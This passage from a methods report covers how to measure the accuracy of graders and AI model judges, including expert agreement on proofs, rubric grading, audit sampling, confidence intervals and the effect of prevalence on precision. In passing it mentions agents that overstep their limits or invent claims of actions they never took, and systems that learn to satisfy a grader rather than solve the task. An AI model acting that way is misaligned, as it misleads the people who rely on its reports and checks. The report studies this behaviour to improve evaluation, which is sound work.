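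That qualification is easy to lose once a result becomes a label. For example, "complies with policy" overstates the result if a program tested only 16 clauses. A rule can also be too strict. Mohammadi's eight rules never caught an agent that looked up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy, so he added a ninth that required the steps of a correct run in their exact order. It caught all 50 planted cases with no false alarms on the clean runs. But when a model operated the desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed.

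In most of those 27 runs, the agent passed the case to a person more than once, and in 17 it did so without checking whether the customer was eligible for a refund. The written procedure requires that check before any money moves. It is less clear whether an agent that moves no money must also check eligibility. The ninth rule settles the question only because its author copied the steps of the model answer.

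There is also no direct way to prove that a rule means the same as the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the two would have to agree in every situation the system could reach, and that nobody can check this while the policy is in ambiguous natural language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests the match indirectly. A model describes each rule in plain words without seeing the original requirement, and the system compares that description with the requirement. This can expose a bad translation. But another of the paper's checks compares the rules with a model's reading of the policy, and it would miss a misreading that both share.

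Sometimes the policy has no single meaning for a rule to capture. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines tests that accept only one action. Where the policy is silent or contradicts itself, an agent can make a defensible choice and still be marked wrong. A grading rule has the same effect if its author picks one reading and doesn't say so.

People can have just as much trouble with such labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time, and their labels converged only when the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. No automated evaluator outperformed a program that always answered "compliant", and giving the strongest judge the policy document lowered its agreement with people to 0.46. Narrowing the question made the human labels usable but changed what they measured, as using a rule does.

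Grading brevity can require judgment, even though words can be counted. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three model judges rated 24 explanations of software failures. The people and the models largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but the models passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity and the people passed 58%. A 100-word limit would end the disagreement, but the label would then measure only length, and a short explanation full of padding would pass.

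*Agreement Without Alignment* suggests that programs can check few of the criteria in scoring guides for open-ended answers. It looked for criteria that a few simple programs could check, requiring at least 90% agreement with a majority of the model judges. Apparently none of the 75 criteria qualified, since the guide used in the next step differed from the original only in layout. Other programs might have done better, and agreement with model judges is a questionable requirement.

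A model judge is not the better choice by default. *PROBE*'s judge failed on policies that the study's annotators found easy. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which studies coding agents that overstep their limits, model judges agreed well with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They agreed less well about whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. Model judges can be strongest where the log contains plain evidence, which a program may also be able to use.

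Mohammadi's results for invented promises suggest that when rules cannot settle a label like "unsupported claim", a particular judge may not be able to either. The planted fault was a sentence added to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The eight rules caught none of these faults because they did not check the reply. The step-checking judge caught nine of 50, and eight of those nine used the same sentence about a voucher. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it.

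Rules do narrow a label, but that objection is mainly about how to name and divide labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* proposes turning each clause of a policy into a separate check and separating out the parts that need interpretation. For the loan record, a bank could require every fact to cite a page in the documents. A program could then label "permanent" as "no source cited" if the citation were missing. If the model cited the payslips, a separate label would cover whether the word "staff" on them supports "permanent". A person could assign that label, or an automated judge that people have tested on that question.

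## How well do model judges match experts on proofs, reasoning steps and rubrics?

An answer key can't settle every label on a proof, a derivation or a piece of medical advice, so a grader has to read the reasoning. Several studies have had experts and model judges read the same material, mostly olympiad mathematics, physics problems, medical conversations and research code. Few of these studies use structured records, but their labels resemble those used to grade a loan record, such as "this step is wrong" or "this requirement is met". "Error present" is the positive class here unless stated otherwise.

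### What counts as one item

A judge can label single steps, a whole solution, or the criteria in a rubric (a list of requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't). This choice changes precision and recall even if the judge's comments stay the same.

Suppose the payslips in the loan example show an income of 2,400, but the model copied it as 4,200. The true debt ratio is then 0.525, which breaks Policy 7, so the recorded ratio and the verdict are wrong too. Now suppose a judge flags only the verdict. If each record is scored as a whole, the judge has found the one faulty record. If every step that depends on a mistake counts as wrong, it has found one error out of three. If only the first wrong step counts, it has missed the income error and raised a false alarm on the verdict. With a rubric, the result depends on whether a criterion covers the verdict or the income.

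Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions by three leading models to recent olympiad problems. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 then judged the same solutions. The precision column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Unit | Items | Items with an error | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
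|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 1,860 | 780 | 79% | 94% | 91% |
| Whole solution | 200 | 158 | 94% | 86% | 96% |
| First wrong step | 200 | 158 | 63% | 79% | 59–92% |

GPT-5 flagged an error in 94% of the faulty solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 63%. Precision in the last row is a range because the published rates don't separate the faulty solutions that GPT-5 passed from those in which it picked the wrong step. The prompt explains part of the drop. When Pandit and colleagues worked out the first error from GPT-5's labels for every step, instead of asking for it directly, the average of recall and specificity rose from 70.6% to 76.7%.

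The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if its justification is inadequate. In their study of physics solutions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) don't count a plausible claim as false merely because its support is incomplete. The word "permanent" in the loan record would probably be an error under the first rule but not the second.

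### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the first error in each solution, because it is debatable whether a later step is right when it follows correctly from a wrong one. Its 3,400 solutions cover problems from school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution alongside a reference solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to five in total, until three agreed.

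The experts often disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or roughly 46% of all the solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the first three agreed on 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones.

The best judge in that study, o1-mini, identified the faulty step in 75% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 92% of the correct ones. GPT-4o's rates were 45% and 66%. Both models are now old, so current judges could do much better on this test. They could still struggle with ordinary material, because the test leaves out the solutions that the experts found hardest to label.

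Yeadon and colleagues found a similar pattern in physics. In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. Much of the disagreement was about exploration, where a model tries an approach and then drops it.

The main study used 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists labelled 174 of them, two models debated labels for all of them, and the lead author settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. Eight judges then read the solutions without an answer key. Three of them show how far apart judges can be:

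| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 47% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest recall because it flagged almost everything. About 45% of the solutions contained an error, so its precision of 47% is barely better than flagging at random.

Fable 5 matched about 85% of the labels, close to the 86% agreement between physicists in the pilot. This doesn't show that it judges as well as a physicist, because the solutions were different and a physicist should agree more often with an adjudicated label than with one colleague. Models also helped to produce the labels, which may favour model judges.

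Newer models haven't always been better at judging reasoning steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, reran the step-by-step test from *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on the harmonic mean of recall and specificity, compared with GPT-5's 85.8. With a longer prompt that asks for a list of defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus's flags had a precision of 82%, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

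In Wang and colleagues' tests, combining judges helped with some methods but not others. When three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b debated one another's findings, they scored 82.3 at 16% of the cost of one Opus run. Majority voting did badly, finding only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps across six panels, because judges, like the physicists, seldom picked exactly the same step.

### Some kinds of error are much harder to find

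*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents LensBench, a test set that breaks results down by type of error. GPT-5.4 screened long reasoning traces for existing mistakes, then inserted errors into them. Human reviewers kept 130 traces in which each error clearly fitted one of five categories. The table shows the strongest and weakest of the five models tested. The error counts are inferred from the published recall figures.

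| Category | Errors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: precision | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: recall | Qwen3-32B: precision | Qwen3-32B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking (needless repetition) | 213 | 86% | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Safety (harmful or private content) | 33 | 100% | 97% | 86% | 94% |
| Knowledge (wrong facts or definitions) | 21 | 64% | 67% | 40% | 38% |
| Logic (invalid inference) | 85 | 80% | 48% | 52% | 26% |
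| Formal (arithmetic or syntax) | 86 | 86% | 86% | 51% | 42% |
| All | 438 | 85% | 80% | 70% | 63% |

The overall figures overstate how well model judges detect unsound reasoning, because almost half the errors are overthinking, which wastes time but doesn't necessarily make anything false. Without that category, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall falls from 80% to 72%. It misses more than half of the logical errors.

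In one trace, the inserted formal error gives the integral of x from 0 to 1/2 as 1/4 instead of 1/8. A program could catch that by recomputing the integral, but it couldn't easily find an invalid inference, which the judges are also weak at finding. Real logical errors may be even harder to find, because the reviewers discarded ambiguous cases and, as with VERA's planted errors, success on inserted errors may not carry over to real ones.

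### Criteria in a rubric

Rubrics divide a broad judgment into smaller questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) prefers such answers to graded scores because people need much more subjective calibration to agree on a grade. Many studies avoid choosing a positive class by reporting macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

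HealthBench uses criteria of this kind to grade models' replies in medical conversations. Its GPT-4.1 grader has a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians score 0.57 to 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Differences in rubric design and medical specialty explained little of their disagreement. The paper concludes that the grader's score is low mostly because physicians themselves disagree on some cases, not because the model is weak.

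Disagreement between physicians lowers the highest score a grader can reach, but it doesn't seem to lower it as far as the physicians' score against each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians labelled the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. The adjudicated labels score 0.858 against one physician and 0.898 against the other, because whenever the two disagree, the final label matches one of them. A grader that reproduced the adjudicated labels exactly would therefore score about 0.88 on average against the physicians. A grader that scores 0.75 is near the level of a second physician but still has room to improve.

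*JHealthBench-L* compared English-language graders with individual physicians on 52 cases that also appear in HealthBench's public data. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, slightly below the 0.728 that physicians scored against one another. This comparison is fairer because both figures use individual physicians' labels.

A team can also compare each labeller with a reference that excludes that labeller's own answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with three chief physicians and 159 answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It compares each physician with the label the other two agree on, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. The automated grader can pass in several ways, one of which is to have a confidence interval that includes the physicians' average score. A smaller sample widens that interval, which makes this criterion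 easier to meet.

Rubrics for technical work can be much longer. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, and together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. To test the model judges, experts graded a separate set of attempts. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, while an expert needed tens of hours.

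With its accuracy of 0.84, o1 would misjudge about 66 of the 416 requirements in a rubric of average length. How much these errors change the final score depends on which requirements it gets wrong, because Starace and colleagues weight requirements by importance. False passes and false fails can also cancel out. The F1 score counts a mistake about a minor setting as heavily as one about the paper's main result, so it measures the accuracy of individual labels rather than of the final score.

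### One mark for a whole proof

A judge can give a set of proofs the right average mark while marking many of them wrongly. If two proofs deserve 7 and 0 points and a judge gives them 0 and 7, the average is still 3.5.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used an automatic grader built from Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark proofs by 14 models. The models' average marks correlated with those from human experts at 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. But when judging individual proofs in IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs with expert marks, Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 44.3% in the right one of four categories (correct, almost, partial or incorrect). The best model, o3, reached 54.0%. The categories are about equal in size, so guessing would give roughly 25%.

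Besides averaging, the tests differed in what the graders were given. The automatic grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, and the judges on IMO-GradingBench did not, so we can't tell from these results how much a good rubric would help with single proofs. Luong and colleagues still found that the automatic grader missed some high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual marks matter.

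With four categories, each mistake counts against two labels. A "partial" proof marked "incorrect" is a miss for "partial" and a false alarm for "incorrect". Someone who needs only pass or fail could merge the categories, which would remove mistakes between "partial" and "incorrect", the automatic grader's most common kind. The 54% therefore doesn't measure how well o3 separates valid proofs from invalid ones. It is also a 2025 result and probably understates what newer judges can do.

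*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that the same automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It recommends treating a gap between the grader's marks and the experts' as a possible sign that a system has learned to satisfy the grader instead of proving the theorem.

Experts can also make grading mistakes. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several people graded the answers to 18 questions to check reliability. In some disagreements, the second grader marked an answer wrong because they didn't know that a result the model cited existed and applied. A mathematics degree may not be enough to audit a specialised proof well.

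### When the conclusion is right

Using rule-based checks, Hu and colleagues found faulty steps just as often behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones. Human labels confirm that solutions with right answers can contain faulty steps, though the frequency varies. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to school problems and 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. In Yeadon and colleagues' study of newer models, 24 of 154 right-answer solutions (16%) contained an error.

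Most of those 24 errors were harmless slips, mistakes in side remarks, or mistakes that the model later corrected. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One was in a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model's argument was that an amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so its answer of "down" was correct.

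Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges the correct answer and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. It fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, though that change could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would find none of those 24 errors, but its recall and specificity on the full dataset would average 89%, higher than any judge scored without the correct answer.

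A wrong answer key does more damage. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven judges that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of solutions flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no key. For Fable 5, it fell from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases a judge had previously named the exact first error, but in 98 of those it now passed the solution. When sound solutions came with a false key, the judges flagged many more of them, and 83% of the new flags blamed a particular reasoning step where the labels recorded no error.

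This can happen by accident. Sixteen of the 99 published physics questions the researchers examined closely had a wrong or physically defective reference answer. A bank that shows its judge the loan officer's decision runs the same risk whenever the officer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the reference answer, and reporting results separately for right and wrong conclusions.

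Like the audits by Leng and colleagues, final answers can't show how many flags are false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran a panel of judges on 1,920 solutions to competition problems. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right ones, so its precision in detecting wrong answers is 42%. Its precision in detecting faulty reasoning could be much higher, but someone would have to read those 505 solutions to find out.

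### What a formal proof checker settles

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in a language such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. No one needs to recheck the steps of an accepted proof, as long as it contains no placeholders for missing parts and no added axioms.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that n − (n + 1) is never negative is false for ordinary integers, but it can be proved in Lean for natural numbers. A statement may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

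The checked proof may also differ from the one being graded. A person or model translating an informal argument into Lean may repair a gap, so the theorem is proved even though the original argument still has the gap. A failed translation is even weaker evidence about the original argument, because a sound proof can be hard to formalise. A grader that labelled every failed translation "error present" could have high recall but very poor precision.

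For the loan record, writing Policy 7 in Lean would add little to an ordinary consistency check, and "permanent" would still have no source.

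## How should precision and recall be estimated and reported for each label?

In the loan grader's table, 820 of 9,800 records contain an unsupported claim. Counting them all would require people to read every record, which would make the grader pointless. Instead, auditors read a random sample of the records the grader flagged and another of the records it passed, and the evaluator estimates the full table from these samples. In this section, "error present" is the positive class.

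### From an audit to the table

Suppose auditors read 200 of the 800 flagged records and confirm an unsupported claim in 160. They also read 300 of the 9,000 passed records and find an unsupported claim in 6. Each audited record then stands for several unread ones:

| | Records | Audited | Errors found | Records that each audited one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 160 | 4 | 640 |
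| Passed | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 30 | 180 |

Precision is 160 / 200 = 0.80, and recall is 640 / (640 + 180) = 0.78. The same weights give the rest of the table, with 40 × 4 = 160 false alarms and 294 × 30 = 8,820 clean records passed.

Pooling the 500 audited records without weights would overstate recall, giving 160 / 166, or 0.96. The auditors read a quarter of the flagged records but only one in thirty of the passed ones, so the pooled sample contains far too few misses.

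Precision needs no weights here because every flagged record had the same chance of selection. *Dear Algo* (2026) makes this point about a model judge that decides whether items match a user's request. The audit covered 300 of 48,876 request-item pairs and oversampled those the judge had called irrelevant or only partly relevant. Pairs the judge called "relevant" all have the same weight, so it cancels when calculating precision for that label, but any figure that combines the judge's categories needs the weights.

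The estimate of 180 misses also depends on the audited records having been chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the audited labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. By themselves, the labels show only that the loan grader missed between 6 and 8,706 errors, since nobody has read the other 8,700 passed records. If reviewers had picked 300 records that looked doubtful, multiplying the misses they found by 30 would probably overstate the total.

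Auditors' mistakes also matter more among the passed records. If auditors wrongly found an unsupported claim in 1% of the clean records, they would add about three false misses to the six real ones. The estimated number of misses would rise from 180 to 270, and estimated recall would fall to 0.70. A second auditor should therefore reread every apparent miss and a random sample of the other passed records, in case the first auditor overlooked any misses.

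### Why flagged records alone cannot give recall

Teams often check only the records that a grader flags, because they have to handle those anyway. This lets them estimate precision but not recall, which also depends on how many errors the grader missed. If 640 flagged records contain real errors, recall could be 0.97 with 18 missed errors or 0.26 with 1,800.

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors check it against the best available method. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

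| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 50 / 55, or 91%. Scaling each row up to its full size lowers the sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%, and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

The standard correction, proposed by Begg and Greenes, uses the same arithmetic as the loan audit. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportions among verified patients to estimate those among unverified patients. The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who got verified. Doctors may break that assumption by ordering a biopsy for a patient with a normal scan and worrying symptoms. An evaluator who picks passed records at random satisfies the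 assumption by design.

A subtler version arises when flagged and passed records get different reference tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a superior test for the positives and another for the negatives inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A team would risk the same inflation if experts read the flagged loan records while a second model judge checked the passed ones. Any unsupported claim that both models accepted would count as a correct pass.

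The correction can also rest on very few cases. In the cancer example, two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans would give a corrected sensitivity of 77%, and one would give 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives, although a single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

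### How uncertain are the two figures?

The loan grader's recall depends on six records that the auditors found. If they had happened to find five, recall would be 0.81, and with seven it would be 0.75. Each proportion should come with a confidence interval to show readers how far chance could have moved it.

The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for rare events. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, this interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The interval also has zero width when a sample contains no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar problems in simulated tests of language models and recommended Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval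 for small samples.

If n is the number of audited records and p the share with the error, the 95% Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the loan audit, this gives:

| Quantity | Audit result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 160 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Passed records with an error | 6 of 300 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
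| Missed errors among 9,000 | | 180 | 83 to 386 |
| Recall, with 640 errors found | | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.89 |

The last row is calculated as if the 640 were exact, but including the uncertainty in precision would change the result very little. The textbook interval for the misses would be 0.4% to 3.6%, which would put recall at 0.66 to 0.94, raising both limits and making the grader look better.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, developed a method that includes both sources of uncertainty, for lawyers who need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. A computer uses a sample of the retrieved documents and a sample of the rest to draw a plausible number of relevant documents in each group, then calculates recall. It repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the loan grader, the interval would be roughly 0.64 to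 0.89. The same kind of simulation works for an F1 score, which also has no simple interval because, as Bowyer and colleagues note, it is not an average over records.

Webber describes an evaluation of legal searches in which the normal approximation gave one team's recall an upper confidence limit of 1.07, although recall cannot exceed 1. The recall estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 0.25, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give a mean estimate of 0.31.

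The size of the whole audit is a poor guide to the uncertainty in recall. A sample of 500 has a nominal margin of error of at most 4.4 percentage points, but the loan grader's recall could be anywhere in a 27-point range. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses sellers of legal-search software of quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall.

A small audit can even produce a higher recall estimate than a large one. If the auditors found no errors in the 300 passed records, estimated recall would be 1.00, but the Wilson interval would still include up to 114 misses, which would mean a recall as low as 0.85. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems by the estimate alone have an incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss.

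### Where should further audit effort go?

If auditors can label another 500 records for the bank, the best choice of records depends on whether the bank needs a tighter estimate of precision or of recall. Labeling only flagged records would narrow the range for precision to about 0.77 to 0.83 but leave recall almost as uncertain as before. Labeling only passed records would narrow the range for recall to about 0.69 to 0.85, if auditors kept finding errors in 2% of them.

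In Webber's simulations, giving 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest produced close to the narrowest intervals for recall in a range of cases, but the precision estimate was poor. A team that needs good estimates of both should set a minimum sample size for flagged records and draw the rest of the sample from passed ones.

An audit can estimate misses more precisely by dividing the passed records into groups, or strata, with different risks. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 passed records cite no page for at least one fact, and that these records contain 120 of the 180 misses. The error rate is 12% in that group and 0.75% among the other 8,000. The best division of 300 labels is about 96 for the risky group and 204 for the rest, which estimates the misses about as precisely as 460 labels assigned at random across all passed records. The larger group still gets more labels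 because each labeled record in it represents more unread ones.

The bank wouldn't know these rates in advance, but a wrong guess does limited harm. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this method for estimating how many harmful comments a platform misses, notes that even a poor classifier can define the groups. People still decide each sampled case, so poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. For groups of similar size, labels are most useful where the error rate is neither very low nor very high, since a few records are enough to show that a group is almost all clean or almost all faulty.

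*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the plan as the audit proceeds. After each human label, the method updates its predictions for the unread records and sets new probabilities for choosing the next group. It weights each new label by the inverse of the selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased even as the sampling changes. A team that keeps auditing until an ordinary interval looks narrow enough lacks this protection, and Webber warns that stopping this way can bias the result.

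### When records come in groups

The intervals above assume that the audited records are independent. Suppose instead that the bank ran ten models on each application, so the 9,800 records come from 980 applications. If one applicant's payslip is hard to read, all ten models may make the same unsupported claim, and the grader may miss it every time.

According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), whether the interval needs adjusting for records grouped by application depends on how the auditors chose their sample. If they drew 300 single records at random and want to know only about these 9,000 passed records, the ordinary interval is suitable, and adjusting it could make it wider than necessary. The interval does need adjusting if they drew 30 applications and read ten passed records from each, because they effectively sampled applications. It also needs adjusting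 if the bank wants the result to apply to future applicants, because the 980 applications are then a sample themselves.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the adjustment as a sliding scale. If records from one application always share the same result, each application counts as one observation. If their results are unrelated, every record counts in full. A common approximation for what lies between divides the sample size by:

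1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of records per application and r is the correlation between their results. With ten records per application and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 300 labels provide about as much evidence as 107 independent ones. The interval for the loan grader's recall would widen to roughly 0.51 to 0.93.

Another option is to resample whole applications. A program draws applications with replacement, as many as the audit contained, and keeps every audited record from each. It calculates the weighted recall, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) resamples 162 tasks for agents that work with patients' records. Each correct run of a task has faulty copies, so the paper keeps all the runs of a task together in each of its 10,000 resamples.

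Neither method solves the problem of very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that even adjusted intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. Resampling gives false certainty if the audit found no misses, because every resample will also have none.

### How precision follows from prevalence

Each flag is either a real error or a false alarm. In a batch of N records:

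real errors flagged = N × prevalence × recall

false alarms = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which gives the formula for precision stated earlier. Dividing the first by the second gives a version that is easier to use:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [recall / (1 − specificity)]

The left side is the odds that a flag is right. For the loan grader, the last factor is 0.78 / 0.0178, or about 44, so a flag makes an error 44 times as likely in terms of odds. How much that is worth depends on the odds beforehand:

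| Prevalence | Errors in 10,000 records | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | 840 | 656 | 163 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 200 | 156 | 175 | 0.47 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 39 | 177 | 0.18 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the records in each row are clean. When prevalence falls from 8.4% to 2%, the share of flags that are false alarms rises to more than half, even though the grader is the same.

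Precision measured on a test set with many errors is higher than the same judge would achieve where errors are rare. Ghafouri's test set has 416 faulty runs and 193 clean ones, and on that mixture more than 97% of the flags from either of the two best judges would be right. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be right if only 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

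*HALLMARK* (2026) makes a similar calculation for tools that look for fabricated citations in academic papers. If about 2% of citations are fabricated, roughly 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, compared with 10% to 11% for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and about 4% for GPT-5.1. Some open models with high recall fall below 3%. *HALLMARK* still recommends high-recall tools where missing a fabrication would have very serious consequences, or where reviewers have time to check for false alarms. At 16% precision, an editor would have to read about six flagged citations to find one fabrication. That may be acceptable for manual review, but flags with such low precision should not trigger automatic rejection.

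An evaluator who enriches a test set with errors can report recall and specificity from it, then calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use. This projected precision needs to be checked on flags raised in actual use, because the test errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors that occur there.

### One grader, several models

Suppose the bank compares two models, one with unsupported claims in 8.4% of its records and a stronger one with 2%. Even if the grader has the same recall and false-positive rate on both, 20% of its flags on the first model are false alarms, compared with 53% on the second. Someone who reads the flags to learn what the stronger model gets wrong will therefore see more grader errors than model errors.

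The assumption of equal treatment is doubtful. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly every judge and in all three subject areas. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which left fewer signs of error for a judge to notice.

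If the loan grader's recall fell by the same proportion on the stronger model, from 0.78 to about 0.20, and its specificity stayed the same, its precision at 2% prevalence would fall from 0.47 to 0.18. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models. A similar change here would offset part of the loss in precision but none of the loss in recall.

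A judge's errors also depend on how similar it is to the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. In tests with 12 models, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each judge-model pair with true labels. The bank would therefore need a separate audit sample for each model, or at least for each model whose ranking matters.

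Single scores that combine precision and recall inherit these problems. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two safety judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations:

| | Violations found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

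B has the higher F1 score. If the test set had equal numbers of violations and safe responses, and the error rates stayed the same, A would have the higher score, 0.80 to 0.69. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, would not change with the proportion of violations. Collot and colleagues recommend using it to choose a judge for comparing how often different models misbehave, because a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference between the models' rates.

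That reason is good for their purpose but not for everyone's. Choosing A over B means investigating 64 more false alarms to find 16 more violations. A bank with few reviewers might prefer B, and it could not make that choice from balanced accuracy alone.

### Averaging across labels

A grader that assigns several labels has a separate precision and recall for each. Suppose the loan grader also looks for calculation errors and misapplied policies:

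| Label | Records that have it | Records flagged | Flags that are right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,188 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Unsupported claim | 820 | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Misapplied policy | 40 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

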